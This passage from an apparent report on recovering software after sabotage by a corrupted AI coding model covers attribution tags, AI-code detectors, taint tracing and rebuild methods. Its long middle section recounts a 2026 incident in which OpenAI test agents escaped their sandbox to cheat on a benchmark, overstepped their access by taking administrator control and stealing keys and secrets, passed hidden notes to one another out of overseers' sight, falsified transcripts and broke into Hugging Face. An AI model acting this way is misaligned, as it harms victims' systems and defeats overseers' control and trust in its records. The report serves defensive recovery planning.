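The Linux kernel's developers tried to make the marks more consistent. Linux 7.0 shipped with a rule that patches written with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). The tag originally gave the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Corbet circulated a proposal by another developer, Christian Brauner, to replace both with "LLM" (*coding-assistants*, 2026). Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags.

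A later version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation adopted the shorter tag. The current page has no attribution section, though it refers readers to separate guidance on generated content. It still bars AI tools from signing off patches, so a named person has to take responsibility for every contribution. That may be all the maintainers need from day to day, but a recovery team investigating one model would need the detail that Brauner proposed to remove.

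Coding tools can also keep session logs of what a developer asked for, which files the tool changed and which commands it ran. A complete log would be more useful than a trailer, because it would include code that a developer later committed under their own name. The log would have to be stored where the tool could not edit it. Sandelin argues that authorship can be traced only if the tool records it while generating the code, and that nobody in the supply chain keeps such a record from end to end. The millions of marked commits show that part of the record exists, and Sandelin accepts that even an imperfect record would narrow a search.

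### Guessing who wrote the rest

Detection software is a poor substitute for the marks that AI coding tools leave in their commits. Horikawa and colleagues removed these marks from commits by five tools and tested whether software could tell the commits from human work. AI tools had written 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the main test. The most precise detector found about half of these, but about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were human-written.

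Some of the commits counted as false alarms may have been AI-written, because the researchers treated any commit without a recognised mark as human. But the detector relied mainly on message length and the size of the change, not on the code. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same projects. The detector ranked the AI commit higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A saboteur could therefore avoid much suspicion by writing short messages. When the detector was trained only on examples from other tools, it also did little better than chance on Claude Code's commits, so it might not work on commits from a new model.

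Detectors that look only at code have similar trouble. *AICD Bench* (2026) contains two million code samples, including the output of 77 AI models. The best detector for telling human code from AI code scored below random guessing when tested on unfamiliar languages, subjects or models.

AI companies could instead add a hidden signal, or *watermark*, to what their models write. In ordinary text, a model can do this by slightly favouring certain words. Code leaves much less choice of words, and *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that forcing a model towards particular ones often produces a wrong command or an invalid name.

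### Tracing one model's work

Suppose the hospital's supplier learns that its coding assistant ran on a suspect model, M. The recovery team wants a list of everything M wrote or changed between 1 September and 10 March, and everything built from it. No single record contains all of this, so the team has to combine several.

| What the team needs to know | Where it could look | Where the chain breaks |
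|---|---|---|
| Which changes M made | Commit trailers and coding-tool logs | People can remove or edit trailers, and some do not name the model |
| Whether M made them between the two dates | Tool logs and the code host's record of when changes arrived | The date in a commit comes from the developer's computer |
| Which packages came from those changes | Provenance records | Many packages have none, and a hijacked build job can produce a valid record for a malicious package |
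| Which programs use those packages | Lockfiles and bills of materials | Suppliers may not provide them, and build tools are often missing |
| Where those programs are installed | The hospital's inventory and installation logs | Old disk images and forgotten servers may not appear |

Say the supplier's developers made 2,000 commits in that period, and 1,200 have a trailer naming M. The team can quickly list the files those commits changed. The list should also include later human edits to the same files, because people often revise a model's work. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of accepted Claude Code proposals had undergone further changes. Some projects also combine several commits into one when they accept a proposal, which can make it unclear who wrote which part.

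The other 800 commits remain in doubt. A detector could help the team choose which to read first, but a low score would not prove that M didn't write a commit. M therefore wrote at least the 1,200 commits on the list, and possibly more.

Finding the affected releases of the booking program is easier, but there may be many. Each release contains nearly all the code from earlier ones, so if M changed one file in the first week of September, almost every later release would include that change. Knowing what M wrote can greatly reduce the source code that people have to read, but it may hardly reduce the number of releases they have to replace. If M edited the build instructions, every program built with them is suspect, including those with no code by M.

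Authorship records are more useful for outside libraries, since M may never have touched most of them. But a provenance record traces a package back to its source, and the team needs to start with M's commits and find the packages that contain them. It can do that only by collecting the records for all the software it uses and searching them together. If trailers identified 80% of M's commits and half of the affected packages had provenance, the team could trace about 40% of the commits to a published package, assuming the gaps were unrelated.

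M may also have changed things without making a commit. If the assistant had access to the hospital's servers from 15 November, it could have edited a setting, created an account or copied a key. Lockfiles and bills of materials do not record such actions, so the team would need server logs that M could not alter.

Where authorship records are incomplete, the team can list what M was able to change. The supplier would need to know which repositories and machines the assistant could write to, and from what date. This is taint by exposure, as at Ubuntu, and it is just as imprecise. But a supplier is more likely to have a reliable record of the permissions it granted than of every line the assistant wrote.

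## Hugging Face and OpenAI, 2026: rebuilding after AI agents had been inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and gained deep access to parts of the systems behind Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. No human directed them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym that measures how well models can break into software.

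Hugging Face began rebuilding without knowing whose agents had been inside its systems, and it replaced every machine it had doubts about. OpenAI first rebuilt one service, but its agents misused that service again within two days. OpenAI later rebuilt far more and also withdrew the models.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and cut off the agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's engineers then reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the four and a half days before the cutoff. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their account at length. 44% of the actions fell on a single Saturday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

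eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that the target of an AI agent sees only what happens on its own systems, so it may have to replace credentials or rebuild machines before the agent's operator can explain what happened elsewhere. Hugging Face had more evidence than a victim normally has because, while fighting off the intrusion, its team recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had been using as a base, and could compare these with its own logs.

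OpenAI took longer to understand its part in the incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

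Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A recovery team still has to review all of them, because it can't tell which ones failed without checking.

### Hosted models refused the forensic work

Nobody could read that many actions by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used AI models. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze.

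The team switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which publishes the model's weights for anyone to run. GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines and decoded most of the data that the agents had disguised. Hugging Face estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The logs were full of stolen passwords and keys, and running the model locally kept them from going to another company.

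It also avoided the risk of using a hosted model that had carried out the attack, because Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work (OpenAI (2026)). Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an early post-mortem of the incident, argues on the website of the training company SANS that such exceptions are no substitute for a local model that the response team has already tested. Hugging Face's experience supports his argument, though few victims know as much about running AI models as Hugging Face does.

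AI-assisted forensics can also be wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tried to work out what OpenAI's agents had been doing. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own monitors see. Even if those logs are intact, a recovery plan that depends on knowing exactly what the agents did is fragile.

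### When in doubt, rebuild

Hugging Face rebuilt any system it had doubts about, according to The Register's account of the post-mortem, reprinted as Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across its systems, and this code looked very much like *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. The team ended up rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean images.

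Hugging Face's rule was narrower than the one Canonical had applied to Ubuntu, which treated anything exposed as tainted. Two-thirds of Hugging Face's infrastructure stayed in place. The rule works only if someone notices something suspicious. Leftovers from a benchmark are easy to spot, but a well-hidden implant would raise no suspicion, so the machine would stay in service.

Rebuilding a server whenever engineers suspect a compromise is practical only if it takes little effort. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits *immutable infrastructure*, in which engineers never repair a running server but replace it with a fresh copy of a stored image. Engineers who can do this routinely have little reason to spend a day debating whether a strange file is a rootkit.

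The images themselves then have to be clean. Hugging Face checked that the digital fingerprints of its published software packages and *container images* (programs bundled with everything they need to run) matched the expected ones, and they did. This is good evidence that the software was not tampered with, as long as the agents could not also alter the list of expected fingerprints.

Lee argues for the rule: "Rebuilding from known-good images beats reconstructing a possibly hallucinated attack path." This is right when deciding what to do with one suspicious machine, but the team also has to find out how the intruder got in and close that route, as Hugging Face did with the two routes the agents had used.

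### Replacing the keys and checking the source code

Hugging Face also cancelled and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution.

The wider replacement was wise because the stolen credentials were hard to identify. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents are known to have taken. The rest were also in the logs, but the agents had encoded them, and investigators had to work out the encoding before they could read them.

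The agents had also obtained a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign login tokens, the temporary passes that programs present to one another. Anyone with that key can issue new passes that the systems will accept, so cancelling the stolen passes achieves little until the key is revoked.

The agents had also gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated build instructions. OpenAI later gave a slightly different account, in which agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal that set off an automated job. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted, and none of the change reached a release.

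The two accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant that nothing unauthorised remained. A review of only the current code would miss a change that ran once and then disappeared. Dubach similarly notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a tampered release does not mean the intruder was unable to make one.

### OpenAI's first rebuild lasted less than two days

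OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have open internet access during these tests. They could install software only through an internal package service running Artifactory. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to it. An alert the next day led responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down.

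Responders investigated on 5 July and found an account and scripts that the agents had set up. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. A rebuilt copy came online early on 6 July, and the security tests resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

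The team had fixed the flaw it knew about and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. This was a reasonable repair by ordinary standards, but Artifactory had other undiscovered flaws, and the agents found them.

The team had also misunderstood what it was cleaning up. Since May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been using the package service to leave notes for one another. The rebuild erased these notes only as a side effect. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not realize it was important. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had set up a new place for messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

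OpenAI had also restarted its tests with the same models. The research model that led the intrusion had been in training while agents were passing notes and reaching the internet through the old service, and OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. Rebuilding the server could not remove what the model had learned. A clean server gives defenders a fresh start after an ordinary break-in because the attacker is outside, but in this case OpenAI itself had let the intruder back in.

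### A key that outlasted its thieves

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package service used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage. They used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI notes that agents with such a key didn't need to keep a hidden program running. If its staff had stopped every test on 18 July and deleted every account the agents had made, they would have found no intruder still active, but the next agents to come across the key could still have made themselves administrators.

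An alert on 19 July finally exposed the activity, but responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring software. They also took control of a *cluster*, a group of machines managed together, in this case by a widely used system called Kubernetes.

The second response went much further than the first.

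| | 5–6 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rebuilt | The package service | The cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage |
| The package service | Returned with tighter rules | Removed from the research environment |
| The tests | Resumed on 7 July | ExploitGym blocked entirely; other cybersecurity tests not automatically allowed to restart |
| The models | Kept running | Research model and its derivatives stopped, and checkpoints locked away |

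In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They went on to rebuild the whole service, so they did not have to be sure they had found every account and every copied key.

Replacing the storage was also prudent because agents had tampered with the package service's cache. From 9 July, it held a container image that they had substituted for the original under the same trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute, but a team that restored its servers from that cache could have installed it.

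### Withdrawing a family of models

A *model lineage* is a trained model, its checkpoints (the copies that developers save during training), and any later models trained from it or on its output. OpenAI had to find and stop one such lineage while parts of it were still in use.

By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, which could have inherited its behaviour. On 28 July, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed because the checkpoint was little used.

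OpenAI then moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It took OpenAI ten days from the alert to find the last known checkpoint, even though the research model had only a few users, all inside one company. A company with less complete records of where it had copied its models would presumably need longer.

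OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on it had also broken into Hugging Face's systems. The model stayed on sale, and Calif used it in August in its work on PHP. OpenAI says in its defence that the tests ran without the safeguards in its products. In experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is a fair reason to treat the two models differently, though OpenAI also had much more to lose by withdrawing a product than a prototype.

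The boundary was also unclear at OpenAI. The model whose agents found the leftover key on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI stressed that the two had differed in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour. An organisation that quarantines models by family has to decide how closely related they must be to be included, and OpenAI had a strong interest in that decision because it was preparing to release Astra.

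The response also delayed other work. By mid-August, OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were also on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

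### A short intrusion by careless agents

The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, and its team cut them off on the afternoon of 13 July, less than two and a half days later. The company could therefore return to images only days old and lose very little. A victim of a slower compromise would lack that advantage; at SolarWinds, for example, the backdoor went unnoticed for almost ten months.

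The agents were also noisy. They repeated steps that had already worked, followed skilled attacks with pointless commands, and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. They often left behind the keys to files they had encrypted, which made some of the forensic work easier. They were not trying to do damage either. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Agents trying to stay hidden or do lasting damage would have made the company's recovery harder.

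The damage also stayed mostly on one platform. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear related to the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that other organisations download. If the agents had altered those models, every organisation using them would have needed to recover too, as SolarWinds' customers did.

Most of what is known about the rebuilding comes from the two companies. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but OpenAI's clean-up was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face also brought in outside specialists, but after the July timeline came out, noze noted that no independent forensic confirmation had yet appeared.

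Hugging Face's source code was easier to check than the hospital's would be, because Hugging Face still had its version history and reviewers could look for changes that no employee had authorised. The hospital's supplier had given its coding assistant permission to change the booking program, so that check would not flag anything the assistant wrote.

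## Rebuilding when the suspect author is an AI model

To rid the hospital's booking program of sabotage by the coding assistant, the supplier needs new source code that it has reason to trust. Searching for unauthorised changes or recompiling the program would not remove the sabotage.

A supplier rebuilding its software may have nobody to ask about the old code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels by what a person still has to approve. At the lower levels, a developer accepts each suggestion or set of edits. At the second-highest level, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits a change by itself, and a person looks only at the finished result. If the supplier's developers worked that way, none of them could explain why an odd line was there.

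### One author at thousands of firms

SolarWinds' customers could check whether they had one of five altered versions of Orion. Users of a corrupted model would have no such list to check against, because the model writes different code for each of them. Even if it used the same trick everywhere, the trick would appear under different names in different files. One firm's discovery would alert the others, as the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor did, but each firm would then have to search its own code for a kind of behaviour instead of a known file.

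Many firms could be searching at once. Anthropic has 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each, not counting those that spend less (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The amount of code involved is also growing quickly. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's study of Claude Code users. Google said AI wrote 75% of its code in 2026, up from 50% in late 2025, according to TechSpot. As a result, the same delay in detecting a compromise puts more code in doubt each year.

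Outside help would be scarce. Maersk recovered with 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, who were available because most of their other clients were working normally. If each of those 11,900 customers wanted 100 outside engineers, they would need 1.19 million in total.

### How taint passes from one model to the next

For the hospital, the cut-off date for source code is still 1 September, when its supplier adopted the assistant. But somebody may have corrupted the model months earlier, during training. The company that made the model has to use that earlier date for its own work and distrust every model it has since derived from the corrupted one.

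A corrupted model can taint later models that start from its weights or train on its output. Public code now includes millions of commits by AI tools, so a rival company could train on tainted examples without ever using the corrupted model.

Older models also write much of the software used to train newer ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed change to the company's code, most of which Claude writes. If somebody corrupted a model in that position, that model would write and check the training software and supply the starting point for its successor. Nobody is known to have done this to a commercial model.

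There is some evidence that taint of this kind would last. Thompson's corrupted compiler put its backdoor into every compiler built with it, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found something similar in coding agents that rewrite themselves. Once an agent had picked up a habit of writing insecure code, its later versions kept the habit, even after further development on clean material. In one system, a committee of AI reviewers had approved the change that caused it. The habit was in the instructions and tools around the underlying models, and the models themselves never changed.

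Roesner and Kohno removed the habit completely in only one of three systems, and only by using their knowledge of the flaw. These were research systems, the habit did not take hold with every model, and an ordinary code scanner would have spotted the flaw. But a recovery team would usually not know which flaw to look for. Withdrawing a suspect agent would therefore be safer than trying to train the fault out of it, and OpenAI's quarantine of a whole model family looks sensible for the same reason.

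If the supplier had upgraded to a newer version of the assistant in December, the code written since then would still be in doubt, because the newer version might have inherited the corruption. The supplier also gains little from having the assistant's own model review the code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That estimate is useful for accidental bugs, but it doesn't show how the reviewer would treat sabotage by a model that shared its training.

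### How long the same staff would need

Suppose an organisation has *D* months of code in doubt and must replace a fraction *f* of it. If its engineers produce code *g* times as fast with AI as without, then replacing that code without AI would take the same staff

*T* = *g* × *f* × *D* months.

The 45-fold rise reported in Anthropic's filing is measured from 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code, so it gives a *g* of about 45. Replacing all of one quarter's code would therefore take about 45 quarters, or just over 11 years, during which the engineers would write nothing new. To finish within a year, the company would need 11 times as many engineers. The work would take nearly four years with a detection delay of 32 days, as at Ubuntu, and more than 36 years with a delay of almost ten months, as at SolarWinds.

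No organisation would attempt this, and none would need to, because the code does much less than its volume suggests. The figure of 45 is also hard to interpret. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. Anthropic's figure for the previous quarter was only 8 times the 2024 level. Output may have jumped over the summer, but the earlier figure was for code merged by a typical engineer, while the later one was an average, which a few very heavy users could raise.

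Anthropic considers even the figure of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thinks the true multiple was somewhat lower.

| Measure of output | Multiple | Time to replace one quarter's work |
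|---|---|---|
| Average code contributed per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 45 | About 11 years |
| Code merged by a typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2 years |
| Research staff's own estimate, March 2026 | 4 | 1 year |

Some of the code would not need to be rewritten because it is no longer used. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written when the totals were lower, estimates that AI wrote about half of merged code, but that the share would be closer to 90% if it included everything useful, such as scripts that someone runs once. A recovery team would still have to check what those scripts had changed. Engineers also revise the same files repeatedly, so the total includes many lines that later ones have replaced.

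Other code, such as experimental tools and long-postponed tidying, is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. An organisation could often manage without this code, but people come to depend on some of it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Discarding those fixes would bring the errors back.

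If only a tenth of the code needed replacing, Anthropic's 11 years would fall to about 13 months. The hospital's supplier is probably in a much better position. If AI had doubled its developers' output and the supplier needed to replace a quarter of the code written in six months, the work would take three months.

### Writing a small core by hand

The supplier could shorten those three months by rewriting only the parts that could do the most damage. In the booking system, these might be the login, the rules on who may see which clinics, and the code that reads and writes patient records. The rest of the program could reach data only through this core. A compromised calendar page could still show the wrong time, but it could not open another patient's record.

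This assumes that the core is small and that the supplier can separate it from the rest of the program. Suppose the core is 5,000 lines long and a careful programmer completes 50 tested lines a day. Two programmers would finish in ten working weeks. But if the old program lets every page query the database directly, they would first have to redesign it.

It also assumes that the supplier still has programmers who can do the work. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not personally written code for about five months. That person could presumably still write code, but Jha and colleagues note that people with little or no programming experience now build and publish whole applications by describing what they want. An organisation whose staff made its software this way has nobody to write the core.

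Handwritten code has ordinary mistakes too. The core also cannot control data after handing it over. When a patient opens a booking, the tainted page legitimately receives the details and could send a copy elsewhere, so the hospital would also have to block the page's other connections.

### Regenerating from a description people can read

A team could instead discard the suspect code and have an AI model rewrite the program from a *specification*, a description of what the program should do. The specification is much shorter than the program and is written in ordinary language, so people can check it.

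Monperrus tried this in March 2026 (*Bootstrapping Coding Agents*) with a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. An engineer can read the specification in under five minutes. Claude Code turned it into a working Python program without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new program the same specification, and it wrote another working version of itself. He concludes that the specification is the thing to keep and review, since a model can regenerate the program at any time.

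The company StrongDM publishes a larger specification, about 34,900 words long, for its Attractor project and leaves readers to generate the program from it. Reading it would take almost six hours at the 100 words a minute Monperrus suggests. That is still far less time than reviewing a large program line by line would take, though a reader would also have to notice contradictions between sections far apart.

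The experiment has two weaknesses as a recovery method. First, a language model wrote the specification, so a team worried about a corrupted model would have to write its own specification or examine every sentence of the existing one. Second, the model that generates the program has to be sound. Monperrus compares a model's weights to Thompson's compiler because nobody can read them and a fault in them could pass into every program the model produces. He checked his two programs by hand against the specification, but a program can meet its specification and also do things the specification doesn't mention.

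The hospital would also have to find out what its old program did. Over the years, staff will have asked for exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as keeping two slots free for emergencies at one clinic. The team could recover many of these by reading the tainted code, which is safe enough if people decide whether each rule makes sense before adding it to the specification.

### Going back to an older model

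A team that needs a sound model could use archived weights from before the cut-off date, much as it would use an old compiler. It would compare the file's digital fingerprint with one recorded at the time, then run the model offline on its own machines.

Few organisations could do this with the assistant they normally use. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so a customer would depend on the company to have kept a clean copy. Customers can store their own copies of open-weight models, such as the one Hugging Face used in its investigation.

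Choosing a date to restore from is also difficult. A copy the supplier saved in August predates the supplier's own use of the assistant, but it may contain corruption from a training run the previous spring. To be safe, the team needs weights from before the corruption, and it may never find out when the corruption happened. It would also need clean instructions and tools, since Roesner and Kohno found corruption in those when the model itself was sound.

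Older models are less capable. Anthropic says the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Its own models fit that rate, going from tasks of about an hour and a half with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. At that rate, a ten-month-old model can reliably complete tasks only a little over one sixth as long as the newest model can.

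A team could divide a large job into smaller tasks, but the model must still be capable enough to do them. Monperrus found that only recent leading models could regenerate his agent. Earlier or smaller ones produced programs that would not run or did the wrong thing. In 2026, weights from two years earlier would therefore have been of little use for rebuilding even that small program. Archived copies should become more useful as models improve, because even a year-old model may be good enough for most of the work. People would still have to give it information about security flaws discovered since its training.

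### Comparing programs from unrelated models

A team that has several current models but no reason to trust any one of them could give them all the same specification and compare the resulting programs. The idea comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, two versions should rarely be wrong at the same time.

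In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students used the same specification and did not talk to each other. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

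Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance given how often each program failed.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes covers them. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs generated by several companies' tools, so choosing a different supplier did not reliably avoid it.

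Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But some groups failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their members had the same fault and outvoted the third.

A larger study found a smaller benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by 12 models for 224 short programming problems. To measure overlap, they calculated how many failures two programs would share by chance. If one fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, the expected number is

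*F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*.

If their mistakes were unrelated, two programs that each fail 20 of 1,000 tests should share fewer than one failure on average. The real programs shared far more. A vote among five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible with unrelated mistakes. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. A team should therefore put its effort into finding models with different origins rather than asking one model five times.

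Both experiments involved unintentional mistakes. Sabotage may be easier to catch this way, because unrelated models are unlikely to contain the same backdoor, whereas they can all misread the same difficult sentence. This advantage disappears if the models were derived from the same earlier model or trained on the same tainted code, and AI companies seldom publish enough about their training for an outsider to rule that out.

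Testing the versions before use would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret signal, since even a million random cases are unlikely to include that signal. Running the versions together permanently is better protection, because when the signal arrives, the tainted version gives a different answer from the others and is outvoted. The hospital might do this for the program that decides who can see a patient's record, which answers yes or no. It could not easily do this for the whole website, because three sound versions would produce three different pages. Voting also cannot stop a tainted version from quietly copying the data it receives, so each version would need to run without an outside connection.

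### Proofs that a small program can check

A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, written so that another program, the checker, can verify each step. The proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only a sample. A backdoor has to make the program behave differently on some input. If the specification rules out that behaviour, there can be no valid proof that the program meets it.

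The proof checker rejects any false step, so the team does not have to trust the author of the program or the proof and could ask the suspect model to write both. The team would still have to trust the specification and the checker, which is small enough for people to examine. The checker also has to run on a clean machine, and the team could build it with tools from a bootstrap like Guix's.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* discusses seL4 and CompCert, two well-known examples of formally verified software. seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. Its proof covers the compiled program as well as the source code, and its developers have maintained the proof through years of changes. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code says it should. This rules out accidental compiler errors, but if the source code contains a backdoor, the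 compiled program will contain it too.

The paper considers such proofs too expensive for most software, a judgement based largely on proofs that took specialists years to develop. AI models could make proofs much cheaper without making them less trustworthy. It would be harder to hand over to them the work of deciding what to prove. If the hospital's specification limits patients to seeing their own bookings but doesn't restrict what the program may write to its logs, a tainted program could copy every patient's name into a log file and still have a valid proof. A model that also wrote the specification could leave such a gap on purpose, so people who understand the hospital have to write the specification or read it very closely.

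Proof therefore works best for parts with short, precise requirements, such as a permission check. It would help little with a page that mainly needs to be easy for patients to use.

### Sharing code that people have certified

If one model had written code at thousands of firms, many of them would need the same replacements, such as a login module or a payment form. Each firm could review its own, but the proposed human-certified module repositories would let them share the work. If a thorough review of a login module took 30 working days, one shared review would save 11,900 firms about 357,000 working days in total.

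A module would enter the collection in four stages. Automated tools would check its provenance record, its dependencies and whether others could reproduce the build. Human auditors would then examine the sensitive code and consider how someone might abuse it. The module would run in an isolated environment to see whether it behaved as expected. Finally, the repository would publish it with a grade showing how rigorous the checks had been and a description of its permitted inputs and outputs. Higher grades could include formal proofs. AI tools would assemble new programs only from modules in the collection.

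Microsoft already runs something comparable, but only for setting up cloud services. Its Azure Verified Modules are reviewed and tested building blocks. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes extending the idea to software in general, with stronger provenance and several reviewers for each module, so that no single maintainer could do what Jia Tan did.

The weak point is the human audit, since the developers in Sandelin's study missed most of the flaws even though nobody had hidden them. Under the proposal, the isolated test run is supposed to keep out attacks like the XZ Utils backdoor. This seems optimistic, because that backdoor went unnoticed on real machines for a month. Certified modules can also be combined badly. For example, a sound login module gives no protection if the AI-written code around it ignores the result of the login check.

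Reviewers would have to work without help from the suspect model and start before an emergency. If a collection already contained a few hundred certified modules, the hospital's supplier could build with them in its first week. The supplier would still have to write the clinics' own booking rules, because no shared collection would contain them.

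## What an organisation would need ready, and whether it is worth the cost

Certified modules, clean compilers and old copies of AI models help an organisation only if it has them before the emergency. Its other needs depend on what it does. Suppose a regional water company supplies 400,000 people from five treatment works and 80 pumping stations. Operators run the pumps from a control room, using software from a specialist supplier whose programmers now rely on an AI coding assistant. The numbers are illustrative.

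### Four services and what they depend on

The company first decides what has to keep running. In joint guidance with other countries' agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells operators to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver a critical service, then the customers who most depend on it. Operators should then set a target based on what those customers need, such as a number of gallons a day.

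The water company picks four services: treating water to a safe standard, keeping up pressure for hospitals and fire hydrants, pumping sewage away from homes, and answering emergency calls. It aims for 60% of normal volume. Billing, the website and a model that predicts leaks can wait. Managers need about 15 working days to make these choices, and will spend most of that time debating what to leave out.

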